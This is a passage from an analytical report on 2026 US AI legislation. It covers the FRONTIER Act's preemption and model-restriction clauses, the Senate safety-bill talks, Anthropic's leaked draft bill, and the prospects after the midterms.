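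Another clause would make this procedure the only way for any federal official, including the president, to restrict a frontier model because of an imminent catastrophic risk. A company could sue over a restriction that bypassed the procedure. The sponsors may have been thinking of June, when the administration used export controls to force Anthropic to withdraw Fable 5. But the clause covers only restrictions imposed because of such a risk, so officials who said they were protecting a trade secret from foreign rivals, or enforcing a defense contract, could argue that it did not apply to them.

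The White House had not asked for anything like this in March. The bill would also create an Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security, who would have 180 days to write rules for safety plans. Supporters could say that an official in an existing department is not a "new federal rulemaking body", but the difference might not matter to companies subject to the rules.

#### Much less preemption

The FRONTIER Act would bar states from imposing "new substantive obligations" on AI developers in three areas of frontier safety: disclosing how a company manages catastrophic risks, outside audits of those efforts, and incident reports. This would remove the central parts of California's and New York's frontier laws. Colorado's notices to rejected tenants and Minnesota's ban on nudification tools would stay because neither concerns catastrophic risk. California's training-data summaries, which the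 June draft would have preempted, would apparently survive for the same reason.

The carve-outs resemble the White House's but are clearer. States could keep laws "specifically relating to the protection of minors" from harms caused by AI, including rules on age checks and parental controls. That adopts the generous reading of the framework's child-safety exception that Josh Hawley had relied on. States could also keep generally applicable laws and rules on their own use of AI, as the White House wanted. The drafters may have taken these exceptions from the framework, but Trump's December order already contained the ones on children and state purchasing.

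The preemption section also has problems. California's lawyers could argue that it doesn't cover duties already in force because they are not "new", though the bill also forbids states to "enforce" such laws, which suggests that Congress meant to include existing ones. Unlike the preemption in the June draft, the section has no expiry date. It would also take effect without delay, while companies would have a year to publish their federal safety plans. For much of that year, a developer might not have to publish a plan under either state or federal law, which is the gap Beyer had warned about in March.

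LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* listed the bill in September as H.R. 9925, pending before Guthrie's committee and also referred to Brian Babin's. Both chairs had signed the House leaders' endorsement of the framework. Saxena (2026) reported on 17 September, in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*, that none of the eleven bills had reached the House floor.

### The Senate talks and Anthropic's draft

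In the Senate, Thune and Cruz were negotiating a separate safety bill with Amy Klobuchar, a Minnesota Democrat. *Bipartisan AI safety bill gains momentum on the Hill* (Gold, 2026) reported on 10 September that sources considered it the only AI safety bill with a chance before 2027. The immediate cause was a warning from an Anthropic researcher who had resigned. *Autonomous cyberattacks fuel US Congress AI focus through 2026 midterms and beyond* (LaCasse, 2026) also reports that the resignation largely motivated the effort, amid recent cyber incidents. Neither article traces the bill to the framework.

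The senators had published no text, so the reported terms come from aides and lobbyists. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) reports that companies with the most advanced models would have a duty of care to design them with the goal of preventing catastrophic risks. The government could block the release of some unsafe models, and companies could challenge those decisions in federal court. The bill would also override state AI laws, its clearest overlap with what the White House wanted.

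Reuters' *US Senators Mull Pact Requiring AI Giants to Prevent Catastrophic Risks* (2026) adds that the commerce secretary might be able to demand proof that a developer was taking reasonable steps. If only the secretary could enforce that duty, the White House's warning about open-ended liability would apply less strongly than it does to a duty that any injured user could sue over. A government power to block models is still far from the light regulation the White House described in March.

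The negotiators disagreed about who should run the safety tests. Klobuchar said any agreement must require developers to work with government experts to verify and test their models. Maria Cantwell, the senior Democrat on Cruz's committee, was not leading the talks but made her concerns public on 9 September (Gold, 2026, *Disagreements reemerge in bipartisan AI safety talks*). Cruz had cancelled a committee vote before the August recess to focus on child safety.

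Trump's position was another obstacle. Roll Call's *AI threats confront a Congress far from erecting guardrails* (2026) reported in mid-September that there was no consensus and that the president still opposed regulation. Two weeks later, Everett and Gold's *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate* (2026) reported that the talks had stalled and that the senators might not introduce a bill before the election.

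Anthropic had been circulating its own bill, which Politico published on 16 October. The Next Web's article *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* describes two important differences from the FRONTIER Act. Under Anthropic's bill, outside evaluators would not need a license, and the government would have to convince a court of an imminent catastrophic risk before it could block a model. Under the FRONTIER Act, the secretary could act first and the company would have to sue. Anthropic's version gives a developer more protection against a mistaken or political order, but it could also leave a dangerous model in use while the court considers the case.

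Safety advocates thought Anthropic's bill was weaker than the main one already before Congress. Anthropic's bill would also override some state laws, and the company admitted that the wording was "not precise enough" and promised to rewrite it. By October, the House sponsors, the Senate negotiators and Anthropic had all proposed some preemption of state law, and all had tied it to federal duties on frontier developers that the White House had left out of its framework.

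### Before and after the midterms

By mid-September, no bill that carried out a major part of the framework had passed both chambers. The Senate had passed COPPA 2.0 in March and the House had passed the KIDS Act in June. The amended KOSA had cleared only a committee. In August, Steptoe's *Federal AI Legislative Tracker* (2026) still listed the NO FAKES Act as only introduced, although the White House had reportedly wanted it in the summer package.

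On 16 September the House also passed a bill on data centers and electricity costs. According to the Associated Press, it would require state regulators to consider a standard under which utilities charge data centers for the full cost of the new power. The subject comes from the framework's second section, but the bill would do less than the White House asked, because a state commission could consider the standard, reject it and let household bills rise. Public anger about electricity bills and the companies' promise to pay more also gave members reasons to act without prompting from the White House.

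Democrats won both chambers in November and take control in January. In *The New Congress Has a Unique Opportunity for a Sensible Approach*, written for the libertarian Cato Institute, Londono (2026) noted that new members wanted AI regulation but that Trump would likely veto any bill that went too far. Londono saw this as an opening for light rules that address the main concerns. The newsletter Transformer was more optimistic about strong legislation and considered it much more likely after the election, but agreed that it would need Trump's signature.

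The veto model described earlier supports part of Londono's argument. If Trump will sign nothing above a certain level of regulation, electing members who want more regulation does not raise that level. But the Democrats will now control whether preemption comes to a vote, and Trump can't obtain it by vetoing their bills. They could offer him a narrow form of preemption, like the one in the FRONTIER Act, in exchange for duties he would otherwise refuse. They could also pass those duties alone and make him veto them.

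The outgoing Congress still had a short session after the election, when members often finish the defense bill that the Judiciary leaders had hoped to use. Any bill left unpassed expires when the new Congress begins on 3 January. Obernolte and Trahan would then have to reintroduce the FRONTIER Act in a House where Democrats choose the committee chairs.
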